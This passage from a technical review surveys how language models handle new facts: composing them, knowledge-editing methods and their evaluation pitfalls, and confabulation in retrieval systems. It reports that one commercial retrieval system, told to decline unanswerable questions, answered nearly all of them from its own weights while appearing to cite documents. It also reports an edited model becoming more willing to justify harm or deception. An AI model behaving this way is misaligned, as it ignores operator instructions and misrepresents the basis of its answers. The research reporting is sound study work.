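Some questions require a model to combine two new facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 biomedical facts at once, in question form. The models had known only about 4–5% of such facts beforehand. One fact was that embryos express the protein IGFBP3, and another was that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked the models which drug targets the proteins that embryos express.

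The researchers also looked for the missing answer inside the network with a technique they call self-patching. While the model worked on a question, they copied the internal vectors for "embryo" from one layer into another and let the calculation continue from there. This makes what the model has computed at one layer available at another without adding outside information.

| Model | Trained facts recalled (%) | Two-step questions (%) | Two-step questions with patching (%) |
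|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 |

The models recalled almost every fact but could rarely combine two of them. They did much better, scoring 77–87%, when asked what two things had in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. But they had already learned to give that answer for each drug separately.

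Dai and colleagues propose that the middle layers combine facts, but that training leaves the new fact in earlier or later layers, which is enough for the model to recall it directly. Consistent with this, the most effective patches moved vectors from early or late layers into the middle ones.

The patching figures are an upper bound, because the researchers counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer. For Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, that allows 1,296 attempts per question. Copying in vectors from an unrelated question raised that model's score only to 18.4%, but this control allowed one attempt per layer, so some of the gap between the patching and control scores may be due to luck.

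In separate runs, the researchers trained models only on the facts needed for one question and tested them after every epoch. In the runs where the model eventually learned to answer the two-step question, the answer was often recoverable inside the network before the model could use it. When the model had just memorised the facts, at least one patch fully recovered the answer in 73% of the Llama runs and 63% of the Qwen runs. Without a patch, the model could answer in only 12% and 5%.

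With LoRA, Qwen 2.5 1.5B memorised the facts after about 11 epochs on average. It learned to combine them in only a third of the runs, and in those it took about 17 epochs. An operator who stops training as soon as the model can recite a fact may be stopping too early, but Gekhman and colleagues found that longer training on new facts makes a model forget more old ones.

Asking the model to write out its steps is a simpler way to help it. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B from 12.4% to 39.0% on the two-step questions, with no change to the weights. The researchers also tried to build the effect of patching into training, with the loss

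$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{middle}}-h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}.$$

The first term trains the model to give the answer. In the second, $h_{\text{middle}}$ and $h_{\text{late}}$ are the vectors for the question's subject at a middle and a late layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The late vector stays fixed as the target, so training pulls the middle one towards it. With $\lambda=1$, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen 2.5 3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, and recall stayed high. Both models still got over 80% of these questions wrong. The training data consisted of short questions, so these results do not show how well a model would combine facts it had learned from varied documents.

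### Learning a software library

A small test with real documentation found similar problems. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal, S and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library. On separate test questions, GPT-4 judged about 82% of the model's answers correct, although nearly half of these included unnecessary details. But the test questions closely resembled the training questions. On one question that combined two topics, the model wrongly said that Lamini could process audio and video.

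The researchers then tested 39 of the library's functions in four stages of increasing difficulty. Only functions that passed one stage went on to the next.

| Stage | Functions with descriptive names | Functions with uncommon names |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 23 | 16 |
| Model describes what the function does | 20 | 3 |
| Model names the function for a given task | 9 | 0 |
| Model picks the function from similar names | 1 | 0 |
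| Model relates it to a similar function elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

The model could describe a function such as "add_data", whose name indicates its purpose, but seldom one such as "test_cache". It may therefore have guessed many of the descriptions from the names. The next stage resembles a reversal, because the model is given the purpose and has to produce the name. In the stage after that, the model was right for one of the nine remaining functions, while guessing among five names would have been right for about two. The model agreed that the one it got right and a function in another product both filter data, then denied that the two had anything in common.

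These results come from one small, old model trained for four epochs on a small dataset. The later stages had very few functions left. For example, the finding that the model could not retrieve any function with an uncommon name is based on only three. "Ilse Marrant" is also an uncommon name, and it gives no clue to the company or the job.

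## Can individual facts be edited without creating contradictions?

Knowledge-editing methods are designed to change one fact and leave everything else alone. Under favourable conditions, an edited model nearly always gives the new answer, but it may contradict itself. For example, it may complete a sentence with the new answer and then label that sentence false.

### Rewriting one entry in a memory

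Most editing methods find where the model recalls a fact and change the weights there, an approach called locate-then-edit. They treat a feed-forward layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact at a time, while MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) can change thousands together. Both work in four steps:

1. Researchers disturb the model's input, then restore its internal vectors one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, reports that edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers.
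2. The program records the vector that enters the chosen weight matrix at that token. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, this vector serves as the key.
3. The program adjusts the layer's output by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. The adjusted output is the new value.
4. The program calculates a small change to the weights so that the key now returns the new value.

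ROME requires the key to return exactly the new value. MEMIT accepts an approximate match in exchange for less disturbance to other keys, a difference that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) sets out. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives MEMIT's change to a layer's weight matrix $W$ as

$$\Delta=(M-WK)\,K^{\top}\,(C+KK^{\top})^{-1}.$$

Here $K$ contains the keys of the facts to change, one per column, and $M$ contains their new values, so $M-WK$ is the gap between what the memory should return and what it returns now. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys of existing facts. In directions that many old keys share, $C$ is large and the update changes little.

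Suppose Owen Pell also runs another invented company, Brackmoor Tools, and will stay there. Let Brackmoor's key be $(1,0)$ and Tarnwick's be $(0.6,0.8)$. The memory returns two scores, one for Pell and one for Marrant. Before the edit,

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which returns $(1,0)$, or Pell, for both companies. The new value for Tarnwick is $(0,1)$, so the gap is $(-1,1)$. If the old keys are spread evenly over all directions, $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. With a multiple of 0.25, the formula gives

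$$\Delta=0.8\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.48&-0.64\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

ROME's exact match replaces the factor 0.8 with 1.

| Edit | Tarnwick's scores (Pell, Marrant) | Brackmoor's scores (Pell, Marrant) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| ROME | 0, 1 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| MEMIT | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| AlphaEdit, protecting Brackmoor | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

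In this example ROME makes Marrant the head of both companies, and MEMIT only just avoids doing so.

AlphaEdit prevents this by multiplying the change by a projection matrix $P$, which removes the part of any vector that lies along the protected keys. For a protected key $k_0$, $Pk_0=0$, so

$$(W+\Delta P)\,k_0=Wk_0,$$

and the old answer stays exactly the same. If Brackmoor's key is the only protected one, $P$ deletes the first number of each vector. Tarnwick's key becomes $(0,0.8)$, which is enough to make the edit.

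In two dimensions, a second protected key pointing in another direction would leave no room for an edit. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but they also store many facts, so AlphaEdit can protect those facts only approximately. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) tested a version that estimates the old keys from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and edits along directions in which those keys have very small components.

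Memory-based editors leave the original weights unchanged. WISE trains an added memory to store the new facts and retrieve them when they are relevant to a question, and GRACE keeps them in a separate set of keys and values. An added memory grows with each update unless the operator removes outdated entries.

None of this automatically updates the reverse form of a fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. Tarnwick's operator would therefore need one edit for the company and another for Marrant.

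### Why the usual scores are too high

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) defines the three usual measures. Reliability is how often the model gives the new answer to the question used in the edit. Generality is how often it gives the new answer to reworded versions of that question. Locality is how often its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

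Published reliability scores for model edits are often close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct Llama 2 7B's wrong answers, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The edits succeeded only 38.5% of the time on average when the model had to answer as it would for a user.

The usual test gives an edited model part of the answer, because the tester feeds in the correct answer one token at a time and checks each prediction. If the correct answer is "Ilse Marrant" and the model starts with "Owen", the tester marks an error but then supplies "Ilse", and the model may then predict "Marrant" and earn partial credit. The test also ends once the model has produced as many tokens as the correct answer contains.

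Yang and colleagues used 3,000 questions to measure the effect of each condition on Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a simple method that fine-tunes a small part of the model on the new answer.

| Test condition | FT-M (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | WISE (%) | GRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
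| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| No correct tokens supplied | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

Letting the model stop on its own lowered the scores of the first four methods by 17 to 37 points. The models often gave the new answer and then spoiled it by continuing. One correctly gave April 1 for April Fools' Day, then said the day "ends at noon on April 2nd." Another kept repeating Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name. Some of these models had therefore learned the fact but failed to stop, though a customer would get a bad answer either way.

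Other scoring choices can change which method looks best. Pohl and colleagues made 16 edits at a time to GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. MEMIT ranked first of four methods when an edit counted as successful if the new answer was more likely than the old one, but last when each token of the new answer had to be the model's top prediction. Searching the model's text for the right answer can also give undeserved credit. One model never said which city the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked in, but got credit for "Rome" because it later named Rome as his birthplace.

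### Does the edited model notice the word "not"?

Another weakness of the usual tests is that the new answer is always the right one, so a model can score well by giving it regardless of the question.

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine locate-then-edit methods with questions for which the new answer was wrong. One example edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They edited the model with either a positive sentence ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English") or a negative one ("... is not English"), then asked it to complete either the positive or the negative sentence, giving four combinations.

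The table shows how often the model completed the sentence with the answer from the edit. The figures come from 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, using invented facts from the Multi-CounterFact dataset.

| Edit | Sentence to complete | Does "English" fit the edit? | MEMIT (%) | AlphaEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is ..." | Yes | 98.2 | 95.6 |
| "is English" | "is not ..." | No | 69.4 | 73.1 |
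| "is not English" | "is not ..." | Yes | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| "is not English" | "is ..." | No | 81.5 | 83.0 |

A model that had learned the meaning of the edit would score near zero in the second and fourth rows. The other seven methods did about as badly. After a positive edit, the models gave the new answer to the negated sentence in 67–77% of cases on this dataset, 83–89% on ZsRE and 52–65% on MQuAKE.

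Liu and colleagues describe this as a collapse on all four of their datasets, but their figures show an exception. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama gave the new answer to negated sentences only 4–8% of the time. After a negative edit, it still gave the answer from that edit to positive sentences 34–56% of the time. Reliability was also lower, at 65–78%.

These errors occur partly because the methods take the key from the last token of the subject's name, "Darrieux". This kind of transformer reads from left to right, so the vector at that token is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit therefore stores the same value for both sentences. Later layers can still account for "not", but the edit does not train them to do so.

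The errors on negated sentences may not all come from editing, since language models can also mishandle negation in facts they learned during pretraining. The fourth row is stronger evidence against the edits because the model is completing an ordinary positive sentence, and the only thing that would lead it to say "English" is an edit stating that English is wrong.

Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new statement was true. After MEMIT edits, Qwen 2.5 7B completed 93.4% of the Multi-CounterFact sentences with the new answer but judged only 37.3% of the new statements true. After AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. Tarnwick's model might similarly name Marrant when a customer asks who runs the company, then deny it when asked to confirm it. This agrees with the belief-depth tests, in which models edited with AlphaEdit generally failed to apply a new fact in related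 tasks.

### Facts that should change together

Editing one fact should also change some of the model's other answers. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, an edit makes Keir Starmer the British prime minister in place of Rishi Sunak, so the model should also change its answer when asked to name the prime minister's spouse. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. The MQuAKE benchmark tests them with questions that link up to four facts. RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, includes other kinds of inference and checks whether the edit made the model forget anything.

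Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, tested MQuAKE questions after a long series of edits. With AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to 20.4% of direct questions and correctly answered 9.5–13.9% of the linked ones. With MEMIT, the figures were 0.4% and at most 1.3%. Before editing, the model had correctly answered 36–85% of the linked questions using the old facts. Many of the failures on linked questions must come from edits that did not work at all, so the results do not show how well the model can draw the consequences of a successful edit.

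Pohl and colleagues tested GPT-J on RippleEdits by searching its output for the right answers. The unedited model scored 54.3%, and the model edited with MEMIT scored 47.5%. The edit may have done more harm than good, but the comparison is hard to interpret because some of the questions have answers that the edit should not change, and a text search can count chance matches as correct.

### An edit does not say what else should change

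Ripple tests require someone to say which other answers should change. That is easy in the case of the prime minister's spouse, but Peter Hase and colleagues argued in 2024 that it is often impossible, because a single new fact is compatible with many sets of other beliefs.

The instruction for Tarnwick's edit contains only a company, a position and a name. It does not specify whether Pell retired, moved to another position or now shares the job with Marrant. An editor would use the same instruction to correct a mistake or to record a change, so it is also unclear whether Pell ever ran the company. The answers to "Where does Owen Pell work?" and "Who ran Tarnwick in 2025?" depend on which of these is true.

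A perfectly rational reasoner would use its other beliefs to decide. Suppose that, before the news, it gives a 1.8% probability to Marrant running Tarnwick alone and 0.2% to Marrant and Pell running it together. If it learns only that Marrant is a chief executive of Tarnwick, the probability that Pell no longer is one becomes

$$\frac{1.8}{1.8+0.2}=90\%.$$

If it had started with 1% for each possibility, the result would be 50%. So the same new fact justifies different conclusions, depending on beliefs that the edit does not specify. A language model may not have a single consistent set of such beliefs.

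Invented facts make the problem worse because no evidence can settle what else would be true. If Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue were English, she might have grown up in England, or in France with English-speaking parents, so neither version can be scored as wrong in a benchmark based on invented facts.

Tarnwick's operator knows what happened to Pell and when, and can state it. But a locate-then-edit method needs a separate edit for each consequence, so a small update becomes a larger one.

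### What many edits do to a model

Each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already changed, so the damage can add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's answers about related subjects steadily got worse as the number of edits grew. The model also lost earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another to three models. In their realistic test, the models gave the new answer only 9.3% of the time on average. The best editing method, FT-M, reached 40.5%, while the other five averaged about 3%. Across all the methods, an average of about 21% of unrelated answers stayed the same. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, but the models learned only about 2% of the new ones.

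MEMIT worked best when it made all 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in one batch, but it still scored below 30%. When the researchers split 100 edits into five batches, the model learned most of the first batch and then lost much of it as they added the others. An operator who receives updates every week would have the same problem.

Protecting the keys of earlier edits as well as old facts can reduce this loss. AlphaEdit protects both, but after Li and colleagues used it to make 1,000 edits to Qwen 2.5 7B, the model answered none of the edited questions correctly and scored zero on two reading comprehension tests. On a third, SQuAD 2.0, its score rose from 9.9% to 50.1%. About half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer, and the test gives full marks for leaving them blank, so the broken model probably gained these marks by producing nothing usable. Anyone looking only at this score could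 mistake the collapse for better abstention.

Even a few edits can have effects that short tests miss. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten edits to Llama 3 8B with ROME. The edited model's answers to yes-or-no questions barely changed, but in longer answers it often drifted to the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, which suggests that the new facts had leaked into unrelated answers. The model was also more willing to justify harm or deception, but the researchers do not know why.

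### More accurate targets for each layer

MEMIT normally changes several layers because changing one is not enough. It computes a new value for the last of these layers, then gives each earlier layer a share of the gap between the current value and the new one. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that these shares often push the earlier layers in the wrong direction. Its method instead computes the new value at the first layer and runs the model forward from there to get matching targets for the later layers.

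In one experiment, researchers made 2,000 Multi-CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in one batch and let the model write its own answers. Their change to the editing method raised exact matches from 94.3% to 99.8% on the original questions and from 48.0% to 61.0% on reworded ones. WISE, another editing method, scored 2.3% and 0.8%, respectively.

MEMIT's 94.3% is far above its scores in Yang's tests. Scoring probably explains much of the difference, because exact-match scoring may not cover what the model writes after the new answer. When Yang and colleagues cut answers to the right length and gave no extra instructions, MEMIT scored 88.6%, but this fell to 46.1% when the model wrote until it stopped on its own.

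### Practising the new answer

EtCon, short for "edit then consolidate", trains the model on complete answers that it writes itself. It has two stages.

In the editing stage, the model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers replace its final answer with the new one. They then train selected feed-forward layers on the result. To limit the change, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it exceeds 1.6 times its value before the current edit.

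The consolidation stage uses reinforcement learning (GRPO). The model generates several answers to each edited question. It receives higher rewards for answers that are correct, follow the required format, contain nothing unnecessary and do not contradict their own reasoning.

Li and colleagues tested the method with 1,000 successive edits and used GPT-4.1 to judge the full answers. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on ZsRE questions. The last column gives the share of unrelated questions answered correctly, where an edited model should match the unedited model's score.

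| Method | Edited questions (%) | Reworded questions (%) | Unrelated questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.8 | 2.4 | 38.6 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 | 14.0 | 6.3 |
| FT-M | 16.6 | 15.5 | 29.3 |
| EtCon | 73.5 | 63.1 | 30.2 |

EtCon did far better than the other methods but still lost more than a fifth of the correct answers to unrelated questions. After 3,000 edits, its score on edited questions fell to 58.2%.

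The editing and reinforcement learning stages both matter. With CounterFact edits, the editing stage alone taught Llama only 3.3% of the new answers, compared with 67.1% for the full method. Reinforcement learning without a prior edit raised the ZsRE score only from 2.8% to 5.2%.

The rewards also affect whether the model contradicts itself. Without the reward for consistency, it often gave the new answer and then immediately went back to the old one. Without the reward for leaving out unnecessary text, it sometimes gave both answers, which improved its chances of including the right one. Tarnwick's model could likewise name both Marrant and Pell.

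### Raising one answer without reshuffling the rest

KLOD is a form of fine-tuning that changes one weight matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the new answer even when it is already high, and places no limit on how the probabilities of other answers change. Jeong and colleagues stop the increase at a threshold $\alpha$, which they set to 85%. For a token with probability $p$, the loss that teaches the new answer is

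$$\max\left(0,\;\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

which is zero once $p$ reaches $\alpha$.

A KL penalty keeps the other answers in their original proportions. Suppose the model starts with 80% for Pell, 15% for another name and 5% for Marrant. If the edit raises Marrant to 85%, the penalty is zero when Pell has 12.6% and the other name 2.4%, because Pell is still just over five times as likely as the other name. A second penalty limits changes to the model's predictions within the question.

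The self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues tested would pull the model back towards Pell. KLOD avoids this by leaving the new answer out of the first penalty, but it also keeps Pell as the second most likely answer. If training stopped exactly at the threshold and the model sampled its answers in proportion to their probabilities, it would still name Pell about one time in eight.

Jeong and colleagues compared KLOD with other methods after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. LocFT-BF fine-tunes the same weight matrix without KLOD's threshold or penalties.

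| Method | CounterFact: reliability | CounterFact: generality | CounterFact: locality | ZsRE: reliability | ZsRE: generality | ZsRE: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 83.4 | 74.8 | 36.1 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 99.9 | 89.2 | 51.2 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 86.5 |

These scores come from the usual test, in which the tester supplies the correct tokens. The researchers also let the model write its own answers to 500 CounterFact questions. KLOD scored 99.6% on the original questions and 48.0% on reworded ones, so its reliability does not depend on supplied tokens. But the researchers cut each answer at the first full stop or line break, which would hide any later contradiction.

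Raising the threshold to almost 100% increased the score on reworded questions to 61.6%, but locality in the main test fell from 44.8% to 19.5%. The operator therefore has to choose between having the model recall the fact in more wordings and having it change fewer unrelated answers.

Even at the 85% threshold, more than half of the predictions on unrelated CounterFact prompts changed. In about a fifth of these changes, the model switched to a word from the new answer. Tarnwick's model would make the same error if it started naming Marrant as the head of other companies. This error was very rare on ZsRE.

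KLOD also worked at a much larger scale. After 150,000 ZsRE edits, its reliability was around 90% and its locality around 60%, compared with roughly 30% for LocFT-BF's locality. But KLOD trains on all the edits together, in shuffled batches, for 25 epochs, so the results do not show what happens when an operator adds a few facts each week.

The main tests of EtCon and KLOD also include only questions to which the new answer is correct, so their high scores don't show whether either method passes the negation test or keeps Pell as the answer for 2025.

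### When a narrow edit may be reasonable

All these tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the results vary greatly with the method and the number of edits. A single edit is safest. Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects when they made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, but Pope's results show that as few as ten edits can change a model's longer answers.

An edit makes most sense when the old answer was always wrong and few other facts depend on it. For example, if the model gives the wrong year for Tarnwick's founding, the operator wants the new year in every context, including questions about the past. The operator can use the edit as a temporary correction and keep the original weights in case the edit causes trouble.

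Before releasing the edited model, the operator should read its full answers to questions about the edited fact, including negated and true-or-false versions. Questions about similar companies would show whether the edit also changed the model's answers about them.

Marrant's appointment is poorly suited to this kind of editing. The model would need to name Marrant when asked who holds the job, name the job when asked what Marrant does, still name Pell for earlier dates, and give Pell's new position. These changes alone require several edits about the same two people.

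## Does retrieval prevent confabulation?

Retrieval suits Marrant's appointment better than editing does, because the model can read in one announcement who left, who took over and when. It also greatly reduces wrong answers when the retrieved documents contain the answer. When they do not, a model often answers anyway, and it can be more likely to answer wrongly with a passage on the right subject than with no passage.

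### Where errors enter

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a retrieval system of the kind that companies use and traced its wrong answers to the stage that caused them. Such a system works in five steps, and each can go wrong:

1. A program splits the documents into passages, called chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector. A split can separate a statement from the name it refers to. The system missed a passage about typhoons in the Philippines because the passage said only "the country".
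2. The system converts the question into a vector and fetches the chunks with the most similar vectors. When one question asked about two companies, all the top chunks were about only one of them.
3. A second model, the reranker, reorders the chunks and keeps the best. For a question about which stock exchange a company used, it kept irrelevant chunks that mentioned New York. The system answered "The New York Stock Exchange", although the documents did not say.
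4. The system places the chosen chunks in the model's context with the question. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, note that models often overlook relevant text in the middle of a long input.
5. The model writes the answer. In one case, the chunks mentioned 2018 but said nothing about fundraising, and the model stated that the company had raised no funds in December 2018.

The last example would be easy to miss in a test because a denial looks more cautious than an invented sum of money, even though the documents supported neither.

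The system incorrectly answered 832 of 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. Leung and colleagues then split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the model.

| Stage that caused the error | Wrong answers before the changes | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the documents | 239 | 88 |
| Search | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Writing the answer | 272 | 288 |
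| Total | 832 | 534 |

Better search removed over a third of the errors, but it did not help with those the model made itself. The number of answers with fabricated content rose from 34 to 53. These counts are approximate because a program assigned each error to a stage, and its assignments matched those of human annotators only 57.8% of the time. It also attributed errors to the model more often than the annotators did.

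### When the documents do not contain the answer

A passage can be relevant without containing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a context as sufficient if and only if it supports some plausible answer to the question. In an example from *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), the question is which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN as the laboratory is sufficient, but one that only explains what a 404 error means is not, even though it is relevant.

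Context can be sufficient under this definition even if the answer it supports is false. Last year's annual report would be sufficient context for "Who runs Tarnwick Instruments?", although it supports an outdated answer, Owen Pell. If the system also retrieves the announcement, the two documents contradict each other, and the context is sufficient only if it shows which one is current.

The researchers labeled the contexts in 115 examples by hand, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the same examples. The model agreed with them on 93%. Checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the text agreed on only 80.9%, and an operator could not use that check on a live question because the correct answer would not be available.

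The researchers used this automatic judge on three sets of questions. In MuSiQue, a set where each question requires combining several facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient. Large models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) answered well when the context was sufficient, but when it was insufficient they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Gemma, a smaller model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Questions with insufficient context may be harder to begin with, which could explain part of the rise. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the original study, suggest that the extra text makes the model more confident.

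Refusing whenever the context is insufficient would also discard correct answers. The leading models were still right 35–62% of the time with insufficient contexts, sometimes because the passage filled a gap in what they already knew. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict whether an answer would be wrong, and withheld the riskiest answers. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct rose by 2–10%. Fine-tuning was less successful, making Mistral 3 abstain more often but also give fewer correct answers.

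Another approach is to make a failed search easier to recognise. A similarity search returns the nearest passages even if none contains the answer, whereas a search for exact terms can return nothing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested this with systems in which the model decides what to search for and when to stop. The researchers removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. With ordinary search, the model refused to answer 76.7% of the questions and answered 12.8% incorrectly. When it searched with explicit logical conditions on words, it refused 82.8% and answered 8.3% incorrectly.

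### Results for newer models

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports a test of three commercial retrieval systems in August 2026. The researchers gave every system the same set of web documents, one for each of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions as "canaries", because a system that relies on its documents should decline to answer them. They asked every question three times, which gave 54 canary trials per system.

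| System | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Canary trials answered | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6 | 55.4 | 16.0 | – | – |
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.4 | 94.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 12 | 6 |
| Google, with Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 53 | 33 |
| CustomGPT.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6 | 2.3 | 11.1 | 9 | 6 |

The first two rows are strong evidence for retrieval, which cut wrong answers from 55.4% to 1.9% with the same model. The conditions were favourable, though, because the collection held the answer to 98.2% of the questions.

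The systems behave very differently on the canaries, where the documents lack the answer. Google's system answered 53 of the 54 trials, although it had been instructed to decline. It was right 33 times, which means it drew on the model's weights while appearing to answer from the documents. Do Rosario and colleagues call this a grounding violation and penalise it as heavily as a wrong answer. Someone with a general-knowledge question might welcome those 33 answers, but Tarnwick's operator would not want a model that falls back on its weights, because it would name Owen Pell.

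The canary results rest on only 18 questions, and asking the same question three times does not give three independent tests. The researchers also work for CustomGPT.ai, whose system answered the fewest canary questions. However, they ranked OpenAI's system first overall, and CustomGPT.ai's was the only retrieval system not given the instruction to decline.

Longer contexts can increase confabulation. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested models with questions about things that did not exist, using contexts of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most models invented more as the context grew. GLM-4.6's fabrication rate rose from 10.2% to 78.6%, but Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 40.9% at the shortest length to 15.2% at the longest. Tarnwick's operator should therefore ask the model about the non-existent Lisbon office with as many documents in the context as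 customers' questions will normally retrieve.

### When the documents and the weights disagree

A knowledge conflict arises when a document supports one answer and the model's weights favour another. In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) divide questions into four cases, where the correct answer is in only the weights, only the documents, both or neither, and train the model to respond differently in each.

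| Correct answer in the weights? | Correct answer in the documents? | Response that training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The correct answer |
| Yes | No | The correct answer, from the weights |
| No | Yes | The correct answer, from the documents |
| No | No | "I don't know" |

The second row conflicts with the canary test. When the search fails, Shin and colleagues want a model to give the answer if it has learned it, but Do Rosario and colleagues would penalise that answer. Shin and colleagues' approach suits facts that do not change. For a fact that has changed, it depends on the model detecting that its own answer is out of date. If the search misses the announcement about Marrant, the model may treat "Owen Pell" as still correct and give that answer confidently.

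The last two rows can look identical to the model. Suppose it retrieves a document naming the chief executive of a company it has never encountered. It should repeat the name if the document is right and abstain if the document is false, but it has nothing in its weights to tell which is the case. A forged announcement of Marrant's appointment would look much like the real one, so the operator has to control which documents enter the collection.

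A model may accept a false document even when it already knows the correct fact. In the belief-depth tests by Slocum and colleagues, a false search result swayed the original model on most kinds of fact. This happens because of the same flexibility that lets a true document correct an outdated answer.

A single confidence score can hide a conflict, because a model may be unsure either because it has little evidence or because two strong pieces of evidence disagree. ERA uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps these apart by setting aside part of the belief as "undecided". The conflict between two sources is the sum, over all pairs of incompatible answers, of the support from one source multiplied by the support from the other. Say the weights give Pell 80% support and leave 20% undecided, while the documents give Marrant 90% and leave 10% undecided. The conflict is

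$$0.8\times0.9=0.72.$$

If the weights gave Pell only 10% and left 90% undecided, the conflict score would be 0.09. ERA uses this score to adjust the training, and Shin and colleagues report that it balances answering and abstaining better than earlier methods.

Documents can also contradict one another, as they do in three questions in *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction in all three, while many other models relied on one document without checking it against the rest. Three questions are too few to rank the models, but Tarnwick's operator should expect this error if the annual report and the announcement appear together.

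### Refusing when the answer is there

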